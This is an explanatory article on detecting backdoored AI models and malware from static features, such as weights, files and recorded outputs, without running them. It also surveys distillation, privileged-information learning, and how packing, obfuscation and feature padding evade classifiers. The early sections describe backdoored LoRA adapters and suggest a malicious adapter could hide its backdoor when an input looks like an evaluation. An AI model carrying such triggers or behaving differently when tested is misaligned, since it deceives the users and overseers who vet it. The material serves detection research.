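# Detecting misbehaviour in AI systems from static features without running them

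## What static and dynamic evidence are

Static detection of misbehaviour means judging an AI system without running it, by examining the numbers that make up the model, the code that comes with it, or text it has already produced. Dynamic detection means running the system and recording what it does. Antivirus companies have long used both methods on ordinary software, and static methods for AI are largely modelled on theirs.

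A company that operates a site where anyone can upload a model wants to find the few models that would harm a user. Hugging Face, the best-known such site, has more than 3 million models, according to Huang (2026) in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. The operator may have thousands to vet at a time, and it cannot run each one on every input, because a language model accepts any text up to some length and there are far too many such texts to try. It also cannot rely on users to notice trouble, since many models have few users. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that about half the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. An operator could run those 200 at length, but for the rest it needs a method that takes less computation. Reading files takes little, and Cisco, the networking company, has undertaken to scan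 every public file that users upload to Hugging Face.

### Features, observations and labels

A *static feature* is a property that someone reads from an artefact (a file, a piece of code, a model's weights or recorded text) without running it. Examples include the length of a file and the largest number in a matrix of weights. A *dynamic observation* is a record of what a program or model does when it runs, such as a list of the files that a suspect program opened inside a *sandbox*, an isolated machine where analysts run and watch such programs. A *label* is the verdict, harmful or harmless, attached to a training example.

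The *weights* of a neural network are the numbers it learns in training, and they determine how it responds to any input. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model, the *base model*, further on new data for a narrower purpose. People who fine-tune a large model often leave its weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an *adapter*. The usual kind, LoRA, consists of pairs of thin matrices, and the product of each pair is a change to one part of the base model.

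Much of the research concerns one sort of misbehaviour, the *backdoor*. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the research non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines a backdoor as a modification that makes a model behave differently on inputs that activate a secret *trigger*, and much as before on ordinary inputs. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adapter that outputs "HACKED" whenever the text contains the token "cf". The adapter works normally for a user who never types "cf".

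### What counts as static for an AI system

The artefact may be the model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of looking for backdoors that came out of a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Weight analysis is static because it looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. Trigger inversion works backwards to find the input that sets off the backdoor, which requires running the model, so it is dynamic even though it starts from the same file. Recording a network's internal activity while it processes test inputs is also dynamic. Multiplying an adapter's two matrices together is static because it is arithmetic on stored numbers and no text passes through the model.

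Code and other files shipped with a model also count as static evidence. Some models on public sites come with Python code that executes as soon as a user loads them, so an inspector can run it by accident. A static scanner has to read the bytes of such a file without loading it.

Recorded outputs are the least obvious case of static evidence, because the model had to run to produce them. A detector that reads a program written by a language model is still static if it runs neither the program nor the model. It can judge only the program it reads, and a clean program is weak evidence about the next one the model writes. The detector may itself be a large neural network that has to run, but it is still static because it doesn't run the system it is judging.

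Usage varies a little. ARC applies "dynamic" to a defence that checks each input as it reaches a working model to see whether it is a trigger. An operator vetting uploads instead has to determine whether a model has a backdoor at all before anyone uses it.

### Training on runs, deploying on features

A static detector still needs examples to learn from, and somebody has to establish the truth about those examples by other means. The usual scheme pays for the expensive evidence once:

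1. Collect a limited number of systems and obtain a label *y* for each. Either run the system and watch it, or build it so that its behaviour is known from the start.
2. Compute for each system *x* a list of cheap static features, *s(x)*.
3. Fit a function *f* so that *f(s(x))* predicts *y* as well as possible on those examples.
4. When a new system arrives, compute its features and apply *f*, without running it.

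Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues applied this scheme. For each of three families of small language models, they built 400 harmless adapters, trained on eight ordinary datasets, and 100 adapters with a planted backdoor. Their *s(x)* was a list of 20 statistics computed from the adapter's matrices. For *f* they used logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the features and converts it to a score between 0 and 1, and they flagged every adapter whose score reached a threshold. They then tested the detector on 100 new adapters, half of them with backdoors, and in every family it classified all 100 correctly. This result is limited to new adapters that used the same two triggers and datasets as the old ones, and it assumes an attacker who does not design the adapter to evade this particular detector.

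A detector can use any feature that accompanies the harm in its training examples, even if the feature doesn't cause the harm. This makes the method flexible, because nobody has to know the trigger or understand how the backdoor works inside the network. It also means the detector can fail when later models differ from those in the training examples.

### Measuring a detector

Detectors of this kind produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which to flag an item. Suppose a detector scores five adapters whose true nature the tester knows:

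| Adapter | Truth | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.9 |
| B | harmless | 0.7 |
| C | harmful | 0.6 |
| D | harmless | 0.4 |
| E | harmless | 0.1 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags both harmful adapters, A and C, but also flags B, one of the three harmless adapters, so its false-positive rate is 33%. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags only A, so the false-positive rate falls to zero, but it misses C.

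*AUC*, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. The table has two harmful adapters (A and C) and three harmless ones (B, D and E), which makes six pairs of one harmful and one harmless adapter. A scores above all three harmless adapters, while C scores above D and E but below B. The harmful adapter scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes.

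A respectable AUC does not guarantee a usable threshold. In the table, every threshold that catches both A and C also flags B. When harmful and harmless scores overlap like this, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues pick the threshold with the largest gap between the share of harmful items caught and the false-positive rate. For these five adapters, that threshold is 0.6, which flags A, B and C. The rule weighs the two rates equally, which may suit a balanced test set better than a public site. On a site with 3 million mostly harmless models, a false-positive rate of even 1% would mean about 30,000 false alarms.

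### Why neither kind of evidence is complete

Reading a program cannot settle every question about what it will do. Rice (1953) proved, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, that no general procedure can take the text of any program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs or none have that property. This result is now called Rice's theorem. For example, no procedure can always tell from a program's text whether it outputs a password on some input.

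*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal version of the argument for AI. Suppose a verifier could read any program and always decide correctly whether it is safe. An adversary could then write a program that contains a copy of the verifier and can reproduce its own text. When run, the program applies the verifier to that text. If the verdict is "safe", the program gives a harmful output on at least one input; if the verdict is "unsafe", it gives only harmless outputs. The verifier is wrong in both cases, so a verifier that is always right cannot exist.

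Rice's theorem concerns only behaviour, and properties of a program's description remain decidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a 2026 paper on the limits of verification, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Static features are all properties of the description, so anyone can compute them, but nobody can turn them into a verdict that is right for every possible program. Rice added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and a detector fitted to examples is a similar but more modest method. Its makers hope it will be right about most of the systems people actually build. Rice's theorem does not rule that out, but it gives no estimate of how often such a detector will err.

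A single neural network is also not an arbitrary program. Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary network with a fixed input of *L* bits always finishes its calculation, so a tester could in principle check all 2^*L* inputs. In practice this would take too much computation. A prompt of 40 characters, at eight bits each, has 320 bits, and 2^320 is roughly 10^96, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Exhaustive checking can become impossible even in principle when a developer runs the model in a loop with no limit on the number of steps, as may happen with an autonomous agent. Cryptographers have also constructed backdoors that no feasible inspection of the weights can reveal.

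Runs miss misbehaviour for a simpler reason, which is that there are never enough of them. Backdoors stay dormant in normal testing until the trigger appears, and a trigger may work only under narrow conditions. In the image models that Reese and colleagues describe, some triggers worked only on pictures of one class of object, some only in one part of the picture, and some only in one colour. If a fraction *p* of test inputs would set off the backdoor, then *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With one such input in a million and 10,000 runs, that probability is 99%. Even 10,000 runs on each of 3 million models would total 30 billion runs.

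Choosing test inputs carefully helps, up to a point. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a 2026 paper that tests adapters both statically and by running them, includes a run-based detector that needs some inputs to fall near the unknown trigger. The computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues suggest that a malicious adapter might also hide its backdoor when an input looks like an evaluation, citing findings that open-weight language models can behave differently on such inputs.

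A static detector trained on labels from runs can reproduce the errors in those labels. Suppose analysts watch 1,000 programs for five minutes each. One hundred are harmful, but 20 of those do nothing for two weeks, so the analysts label them harmless. A static detector that reproduces every label scores 100% against those labels but catches only 80 of the 100 harmful programs. This is similar to knowledge distillation, in which a small model is trained to reproduce a larger one's outputs. The effect of the wrong labels depends on which static features the mislabelled programs have. If the 20 delayed programs have much the same features as the other 80, the detector may flag them anyway, and the analysts will count those correct detections as false alarms. If all 20 were built with one toolkit that leaves a distinctive mark in the file, the detector may learn to treat that mark as a sign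 that a program is harmless.

Building example models avoids the errors that come from observing behaviour but introduces others. The builder knows which models received a backdoor but can't be sure the rest are sound. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop exploitable weaknesses unaided by learning shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass. A "harmless" label therefore means only that nobody planted a backdoor. Built examples can also be too easy to detect. When the TrojAI team trained fixed trigger phrases into language models, a model given the word "mercury" would complete the planted phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". This revealed the backdoor, so the team had to devise subtler ones. A detector trained on such a collection may learn to recognise the builder's method, and an attacker has no reason to use the same one.

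## Malware classifiers taught by sandbox runs

Antivirus companies can save time by training classifiers on sandbox runs and deploying them on static features, because a sandbox run takes a minute or more and reading a file takes a fraction of a second. Speed matters because of the volume of malware. Two antivirus organisations each registered over 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022, according to *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023).

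In *Fast and Efficient Malware Detection with Joint Static and Dynamic Features*, Ngo, Truong-Huu and colleagues (2022) trained a large neural network, the *teacher*, on programs' files and on records of what the programs did in a sandbox. They then used knowledge distillation to train a smaller network, the *student*, to match the teacher from the files alone. Their best student classified 97.81% of test programs correctly and took 194.9 milliseconds per file, against 70,046.6 milliseconds for the teacher. But the same small network trained without a teacher averaged 97.62% at the same speed, so the sandbox runs added very little to the student's accuracy.

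### Three descriptions of one program

Ngo and colleagues used 86,709 Windows programs bought from a security company in 2020, 43,967 of them malicious and 42,742 harmless. They turned each program into three lists of numbers.

The first list has 2,381 numbers and follows EMBER, the Endgame Malware Benchmark for Research, a static feature set from 2018. Five of its eight groups describe the structure of the file: general information, the header, the functions the program imports from other files, the functions it exports, and the file's sections. The other three treat the file as a string of bytes and record how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, and what readable text the file contains. *RawMal-TF* (2025), which presents a malware dataset sorted by type and family, still used the EMBER library to extract the features for all its classifiers.

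The second list, also static, describes the program's instructions. An *opcode* is the part of a machine instruction that names the operation, such as "copy" or "compare". The researchers used Ghidra, a free disassembler, to translate each file into readable instructions. They treated every sequence of three consecutive opcodes as a possible feature, which gave more than a million features. After dropping near-duplicates, they kept the 33,338 that were most informative about whether a file was malicious.

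For the dynamic list, they ran each program in Cuckoo, a sandbox, on a virtual Windows 7 machine and recorded its calls to the operating system with their arguments. A call might search for a file, for example, with the name of a system folder as its argument. They paired the name of each call with each of its arguments and used a hash function to assign each pair to one of 1,048,576 (2^20) positions in a list of zeros and ones. The list is therefore the same length however much the program does. One sandbox could process about 8,000 programs a week and would have needed almost 11 weeks for the whole collection, so they ran many in parallel.

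### Building the teacher and the student

If the raw lists were joined end to end, the sandbox record would make up more than 96% of the entries, and Ngo and colleagues expected it to outweigh the rest. So they passed each list through its own convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along the list and shortens it layer by layer until 384 numbers remain. They then joined these equal-sized summaries and fed them into a few more layers, which produced a verdict.

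A teacher trained on all three lists (EMBER features, opcodes and the sandbox record) averaged 97.90% accuracy. Without the opcodes it averaged 97.95%, so the final teacher used only EMBER and the sandbox record. Averaging the outputs of several trained copies of this teacher raised accuracy to 98.11%. The student receives only the 2,381 EMBER numbers.

The labels came from the security company's antivirus engine, not the sandbox. The sandbox runs influenced the student only through the teacher's outputs. The researchers checked the labels against Kaspersky's antivirus product and found mismatches for 7% of the malicious files and 1% of the harmless ones, or roughly 4% of the collection.

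### The loss for one file

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a network's output is, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The student's loss has two parts, one for disagreement with the label and one for disagreement with the teacher.

Each network produces a raw output *zᵢ* for each class *i*, here "malicious" and "harmless". The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities:

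*pᵢ*(*τ*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*τ*)

The temperature *τ* is normally 1. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so that a very confident network's output still shows how near a file came to the other class. The loss is

*L* = *α* · CE + (1 − *α*) · KL

CE = −Σ *yᵢ* log *pᵢ*

KL = *τ*² Σ *tᵢ* log(*tᵢ*/*sᵢ*)

CE, the cross-entropy, compares the label with the student's ordinary probabilities *pᵢ*. The label value *yᵢ* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, compares the teacher's probabilities *tᵢ* with the student's *sᵢ*, both at temperature *τ*, and is zero when the two agree. The weight *α* sets how much the label counts. Ngo and colleagues got their best results for this loss with *α* = 0.3 and *τ* = 5.

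Suppose a file is malicious, the teacher's raw outputs are 5 for "malicious" and 0 for "harmless", and the student's are 2.5 and 0.

1. At temperature 1, the student gives "malicious" a probability of 0.924. The cross-entropy is −log 0.924, or 0.079.
2. At temperature 5, the raw outputs shrink to 1 and 0 for the teacher and 0.5 and 0 for the student. The probabilities of "malicious" become 0.731 and 0.622.
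3. The divergence is 25 × [0.731 log(0.731/0.622) + 0.269 log(0.269/0.378)], or about 0.66.
4. The loss is 0.3 × 0.079 + 0.7 × 0.66, or about 0.48.

The student already classifies this file correctly, so the label contributes only 0.02 to the loss. Nearly all the rest comes from the student being less confident than the teacher. If the two had been equally confident, the divergence would have been zero. Unlike the labels, the teacher's outputs therefore show how clear or doubtful each training file is.

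The researchers also tried replacing the divergence with the squared difference between the two networks' raw outputs, which is 2.5², or 6.25, for this file. This version produced the student that reached 97.81%.

### What the runs contributed

The fairest test of the sandbox's contribution is to compare the student with the same network trained on the same files without a teacher. The student's figures below are averages over five training runs.

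| Model | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student without a teacher | 97.62% | 2.45% | 2.29% |
| Student, divergence loss | 97.71% | 2.38% | 2.21% |
| Student, squared-difference loss | 97.78% | 2.26% | 2.19% |
| Teacher (averaged copies) | 98.11% | 1.88% | 1.89% |

The better loss raised accuracy by 0.16 percentage points, or about 385 errors instead of 413 on the 17,342 test programs. The gain is larger than the variation between training runs (standard deviation 0.08 points without a teacher and 0.03 with one), but it closes only a third of the gap between the untaught student and the teacher. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, scored 97.66% on the same EMBER features without a teacher.

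Ngo and colleagues also report a 2.38% improvement for the student over XGBoost, but the XGBoost model used opcodes, a weaker set of features. The student saves time entirely by skipping the sandbox, which took 69,120 of the teacher's 70,046.6 milliseconds.

Even the 0.16-point difference may overstate what the sandbox runs contributed. The teacher had the sandbox record, but it was also an average of several networks, and averaging often improves outputs by itself. The published comparisons do not include a student taught by an average of several EMBER-only networks, which would separate the two effects. The labels are also a problem, because a difference of 28 files is small compared with the 4% of files on which two antivirus products disagreed.

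Distillation did not help a student that used opcodes. The student scored 95.91% alone and at best 95.83% with a teacher. Adding opcodes to the teacher's own features did not improve the teacher either, and Ngo and colleagues conjecture that distillation works only when the student's features would improve the teacher. The student's drop is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that distillation does harm, but it shows that training with a teacher that has more information does not always improve the student.

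### Learning with privileged information

The sandbox record is an example of *privileged information*, meaning data that is available during training but not when the classifier is used. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) sets out the general theory. Ordinary training uses pairs (*x*, *y*) of features and label, and this method adds the privileged information *x** to make triples (*x*, *x**, *y*). The finished classifier must work from *x* alone. In one example, *x* is an image of a biopsy, *x** is the pathologist's written report on it, and *y* is whether the tissue is cancerous. There may be no time to consult a pathologist during surgery, but past reports can still help train the image classifier.

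Vapnik and Izmailov argue that *x** can help, even though the classifier doesn't receive it in use, by reducing the number of examples needed for training. If some rule the classifier could learn sorts all the training examples correctly, the bound on its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. If no such rule exists, the bound shrinks much more slowly, as 1/√*n*, so 100,000 examples give about the same bound as 320 in the first case.

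Their explanation uses the support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. When no boundary separates the classes, the method must also estimate one more unknown per example, its *slack*, which is how far the example falls short of the margin. A teacher who could supply the slacks would restore the fast rate. No real teacher knows them, but privileged information may help predict them, because a pathologist's report can show which images are hard to judge. Their algorithm, SVM+, learns the boundary from *x* and the slacks from *x** at the same time.

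Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, joined this idea to distillation. They train a teacher on *x** and then train a student on *x* to match both the labels and the teacher's softened outputs, much as Ngo's team later did. They also worked out when this should help. Let *S* and *T* measure the flexibility of the student's and the teacher's models. Learning from labels alone, the student's excess error is at most of order

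*S*/√*n* + *e*₁

where *e*₁ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Learning through the teacher, the bound becomes

(*S* + *T*)/*n*^*r* + *e*₂ + *e*₃

where *r* lies between ½ and 1, *e*₂ is the teacher's own remaining error and *e*₃ is the error left when the student imitates the teacher. The teacher helps if the second expression is smaller. This favours a simple teacher with accurate verdicts that the student can imitate from its own features. The derivation assumes that the teacher learns at the fast rate, so it gives conditions for success but cannot show that a particular sandbox meets them.

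According to Lopez-Paz and colleagues, a teacher should help most when examples are few, because both bounds shrink as the number of examples grows. Ngo's student model was trained on 69,367 programs, so one would expect a small gain.

#### Estimating the missing features

*Knowledge transfer* uses privileged information more directly, by trying to reconstruct it. Celik, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Detection under Privileged Information*, describe a version in three steps:

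1. For each privileged feature, fit a function that estimates it from the ordinary features.
2. Train the detector on the ordinary and privileged features together.
3. In use, compute the ordinary features, estimate the privileged ones from them, and give both to the detector.

All the information in the estimates is already in the ordinary features, so the estimates can help only by presenting it in a form that is easier for the detector to use.

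Celik and colleagues tried this on *fast-flux* networks, in which criminals keep changing the internet addresses behind a domain name to hide their servers. Some useful features, such as the spread of the servers across time zones, require slow lookups in outside databases, so the researchers treated them as privileged. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 96.5% with the ordinary features, 98.6% with estimates of the privileged ones, and 99% with their true values.

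The same method failed on malware. The task was to sort 1,746 malicious files into families, which are groups of related programs. The ordinary features counted pairs of bytes, and the privileged ones counted words in a disassembler's output. With estimated word counts, the random forest's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.1%, and a support vector machine's fell from 91.8% to 83.5%. The byte pairs did not predict the word counts well enough. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had noted that predicting a pathologist's report from an image may be harder than classifying the image. Two methods that skip the reconstruction did better, with SVM+ reaching 94.6% and distillation 92.6%.

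*Feature Cultivation in Privileged Information-augmented Detection*, a 2017 follow-up by Celik, McDaniel and Izmailov, reports that privileged information reduced detection error by up to 8.2% for fast-flux networks and 5.5% for malware classification. Both are relative reductions, and the 5.5% matches a fall in a random forest's error from 8.72% to 8.24% in telling two malware families apart. This was the only improvement from knowledge transfer on malware, and with another classifier the error rose from 10.37% to 48.1%, close to guessing. SVM+ did much better, with an error of 5.46% against 8.22% for an ordinary support vector machine, a relative fall of about a third. The 8.2% is harder to trace because the fast-flux error rates in the paper's text imply larger reductions, such as one classifier's fall from 2.89% to 1.81%, or 37%.

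None of these malware experiments used a sandbox. The privileged features came from a disassembler, which reads a file without running it, so they were also static, but slower to obtain. The experiments support the general idea of training a detector on richer data than it will have in use, but they do not show that records of behaviour are the right data.

### How much behaviour adds to the file

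A teacher with sandbox records is useful only if those records provide information that the file does not. Dambra and colleagues tested this on a much more varied collection of 67,000 malicious Windows programs, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 harmless ones. They collected the malware between August 2021 and March 2022 and ran each program for up to five minutes in a sandbox built to counter common evasion tricks. They then trained random forests on static features, dynamic features, and both.

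The first two rows of the table give F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. The last row gives the share of malware caught among 18,000 programs from 1,500 families that were absent from training.

| Test | Static | Dynamic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious or harmless, known families | 0.957 | 0.926 | 0.948 |
| Which family, known families | 0.848 | 0.704 | 0.865 |
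| Malware from new families | 0.815 | 0.898 | 0.908 |

On known malware families, static features did better than dynamic ones because programs from the same family often share byte sequences, which work like a signature. Adding the sandbox record to the static features made the classifier slightly worse at separating malicious from harmless programs, but slightly better at naming the family.

Dynamic features did poorly partly because the sandbox often recorded too little. In more than half the families, an average of 77% of the programs had gaps in their records of the main categories of behaviour, such as files and processes. Some programs may have detected the sandbox or lacked a live server to contact. When runs did produce good evidence, the dynamic classifier did very well. It made no errors on 465 of the 670 families, compared with 242 for the static classifier, but it did so badly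 on the others that it did worse overall.

For new families the order reversed, and the dynamic classifier caught 90% of the malware while the static one caught 82%. A new family may still behave in familiar ways, such as setting itself to start with the computer, even when its bytes are unfamiliar. When Dambra and colleagues trained on an uneven mix, with many examples of some families and few of others, the gap widened, with the dynamic classifier catching 86% and the static one 65%. The test programs were all malicious, so these figures do not show how many false alarms each classifier would raise.

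The later *RawMal-TF* experiments used only features extracted from files, so they do not update this comparison.

Ngo's team split its collection at random, so the test programs came from the same source as the training programs and probably from many of the same families. Dambra's team found that behaviour adds least in this setting, which may help explain why the gain was only 0.16 points. A student taught by sandbox runs might do better on new families if training on the teacher's outputs made it rely on static features that accompany harmful behaviour, such as the functions a program imports. But it might also gain nothing, because its input is still only the file. Comparing students with and without a teacher on families left out of training would show whether the teacher helps.

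## How disguised and newer malware defeats static classifiers

Detecting malware in practice is harder than on the random split Ngo and colleagues used. Malware writers hide the contents of their files, adjust them until detectors classify them as harmless, and keep releasing new programs. Some also write malware that does nothing harmful inside a sandbox, so static classifiers trained on labels from sandbox runs learn from wrong labels.

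### Hidden contents

A *packer* is a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and wraps it in a new file. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) describes the simplest form, in which the new file holds the compressed original and a short routine for decompressing it. When a user opens the file, the routine restores the original program in memory, and it runs as before. The original program's instructions, readable text and list of imported functions stay compressed until the file runs, so static features mostly describe the wrapper.

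A packed file is not necessarily harmful. Software companies pack their own products to protect intellectual property and to stop people abusing licences.

*Obfuscation* means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to analyse. By 2007, some researchers had moved from matching byte sequences to detectors that work out what a program's instructions do. Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, attacked these detectors by hiding the constants in a program, such as the address of the next instruction to execute. They replaced constants with calculations that always give the same value, which is very hard to establish by reading the code. Without those values, an analyser can't tell which piece of code follows which, where the program keeps its data, or which library functions it calls.

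In the strongest version, to find the exact value, an analyser must decide whether a logical formula has any solution. The obfuscator picks a formula that almost certainly has none, and so knows the answer in advance. The analyser's problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. By Rice's theorem, some programs will defeat any given analyser. This technique goes further by letting an attacker make a chosen program hard to analyse. The proof covers only the worst case, so some formulas may be easy to solve, and it applies only to an analyser that needs the exact value.

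Running the program avoids the difficulty, because the processor does the calculation and the analyst can watch where the program goes next. Moser and colleagues concluded that dynamic analysis is "a necessary complement" to static detection. A statistical classifier could instead ignore the hidden values and flag the strange calculations themselves, but it would then be detecting obfuscation, which harmless programs also use.

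Aghakhani's team tested whether this happens with packers. They assembled 392,168 programs, each labelled as harmful or harmless and as packed or unpacked. They made most of these by packing harmful and harmless programs with commercial packers, free packers and an encrypting packer of their own. When the harmless and harmful training files used different packers, the classifiers learned to associate particular packers with harm. Suppose every packed harmless file in training uses packer A and every packed harmful file uses packer B. The rule "B means harmful" classifies all of these files correctly, but it flags an honest company's software packed with B and passes malware packed with A.

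When trained on a better-balanced set of files, the classifiers could separate harmful from harmless programs packed with real-world packers, so packing does not erase all the evidence. But the classifiers failed on packers absent from training and on programs encrypted as a whole. Aghakhani and colleagues also tested six products on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They concluded that the static machine-learning engines were detecting packing instead of harm. Such an engine can score well on a test set in which malware is packed more often than harmless software, but it will raise false alarms on legitimate packed programs.

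### Altered files

An attacker can also leave the contents readable and change the file until its score falls below the detector's threshold. This works because a program's behaviour depends only on the instructions that execute and the data they use, while static features describe the whole file.

Drebin, a well-known detector for Android apps, shows how the arithmetic works. It records whether an app has each of a long list of features, such as a permission or a call to a system function, and computes

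*f*(*x*) = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is 1 if the app has feature *i* and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is the weight learned for that feature. Suppose that a score above zero means "malicious" and a harmful app scores 1.2. Three features that are common in harmless apps have weights of −0.5 each. If the attacker adds all three in places where they have no effect, the score falls to −0.3 and the app passes, although it does exactly what it did before. Removing a feature with a positive weight is harder, because the harm may depend on it.

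Attackers can change byte and string counts by adding content that the program never uses, and change opcode sequences by replacing instructions with equivalent ones. They can also edit descriptive metadata. Many static features are open to these kinds of changes. For example, the latest EMBER features include the old DOS header, which Windows files keep only for legacy reasons. They also include the Rich header, which *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes as undocumented metadata from Microsoft's linker, the tool that assembles a finished program.

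An attacker needs to change fewer features to evade a classifier that puts most of its weight on a small share of them. For an extended version of *TESSERACT*, a paper on testing malware detectors, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) studied a collection in which Drebin had more than two million features. They kept only the 10,000 with the largest weights and found that performance stayed much the same. Aghakhani's team found that simple attacks that change a file's features could produce files that evade classifiers of packed programs.

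The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which adds altered malicious files to the training set, labelled as malicious. In the Drebin example, the three added features would appear in malicious apps as well as harmless ones, so training would push their weights towards zero and adding them would no longer lower the score. The defence covers the kinds of change the defender thought to include. It may also reduce accuracy on ordinary files, because the discounted features carried information about them.

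### Newer malware

Malware also changes in ways not aimed at any particular detector, as its developers write new versions for new systems and start new families. The original *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measures how much this drift reduces a detector's accuracy. It describes adversarial alteration as an artificial worst case of the same drift.

Researchers commonly test malware classifiers with ten-fold cross-validation. They split a collection at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. If the collection spans several years, the classifier trains on some files that are newer than its test files. The training data probably also includes a relative of nearly every test file, and programs in the same malware family resemble each other. A detector in use has to classify new families without having trained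 on later files or on other members of those families.

Pendlebury and colleagues require a realistic test to meet three conditions:

1. Every training file is older than every test file.
2. The harmful and harmless files in each test period come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test matches the share in real use.

The second condition prevents a classifier from learning to tell apps apart by date. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, the classifier can separate them by looking for recently introduced system functions. Breaking this condition raised Drebin's score in the original study but lowered it in the larger study by Kan's team.

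The third condition matters because the usual F1 score depends on the share of malware in the test. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it raises 80 correct alarms and 45 false ones, and its F1 is 0.71. If 900 are malicious, the same detector raises 720 correct alarms and 5 false ones, and its F1 is 0.89. The effect was much larger when Pendlebury's team trained Drebin on apps that were 90% malware and tested it on later ones. Drebin's F1 was 0.94 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.45 when 10% were. The team estimates that roughly 10% of Android apps are malicious.

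To summarise performance over a long test, they compute F1 for each month and take the area under the resulting curve:

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*F*(*k*) + *F*(*k* + 1)]/2

Here *N* is the number of months, *F*(*k*) is the score in month *k*, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. Scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 over three months give an AUT ("area under time") of 0.6, and a detector that made no mistakes would score 1.

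Both studies trained detectors on apps from 2014, about 10% of them malicious, and tested them on apps from the years that followed. The first study used 129,728 apps in all and the second used 259,230. MaMaDroid detects malware from patterns of calls between functions, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

| Detector | Test period | F1, random split | AUT, time order |
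|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 2015–2016 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 2015–2016 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Drebin, larger collection | 2015–2018 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| DeepDrebin, larger collection | 2015–2018 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

Random splits therefore made these detectors look far better than they would have been in use. In the larger study, Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. Most of the loss came from missed malware. In an average month of the first two years, 85% of Drebin's alarms were correct, but it caught only 49% of the malware. The neural network held up slightly better than Drebin in the second year, but no better over the full four years.

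Android may be unusually difficult because both the system and its apps change quickly. Kan and colleagues also trained a classifier on three months of Windows files from the older EMBER collections and tested it on the next 21 months, where its AUT was 0.80. Some of that loss arose because EMBER's creators deliberately included harder-to-detect malware in the 2018 files. A detector for PDF files scored 0.97, but over only ten weeks.

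### EMBER2024 and its evasive files

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a newer collection made up mostly of Windows programs, suggests that drift is slow over a few months and that evasive files are a bigger problem. It contains more than 3.2 million files, including Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs, that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. The researchers trained a classifier made of many decision trees on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the last 12. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier caught 94.48% of the malware.

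They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. At least five unrelated products flagged each one when VirusTotal scanned it again 30 or more days later. The table shows how the classifier did on three groups of malicious files, each mixed with the same 303,000 harmless ones.

| Malicious files | Number | AUC | Precision-recall AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the last 12 weeks | 303,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
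| From families absent in training | 2,709 | not given | 0.899 |
| Missed by every product at first | 6,315 | 0.954 | 0.572 |

*Precision-recall AUC* is the average share of alarms that are correct as the threshold falls from catching no malware to catching all of it. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of malware in the test, which is 50% in the first row, 0.9% in the second and 2% in the third, so the first row is the easiest test. Comparing the other two rows is more informative, because scores were much lower on evasive files than on new malware families, even though the evasive files made up a larger share of their test.

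Ordinary AUC does not depend on the mix, and it also fell. The chance that a random harmless file looks more suspicious than a random malicious one rose from 0.3% to 4.6%, about fifteen times as high. (Joyce and colleagues also give the AUC in the first row as 0.995, which would make the rise about ninefold.)

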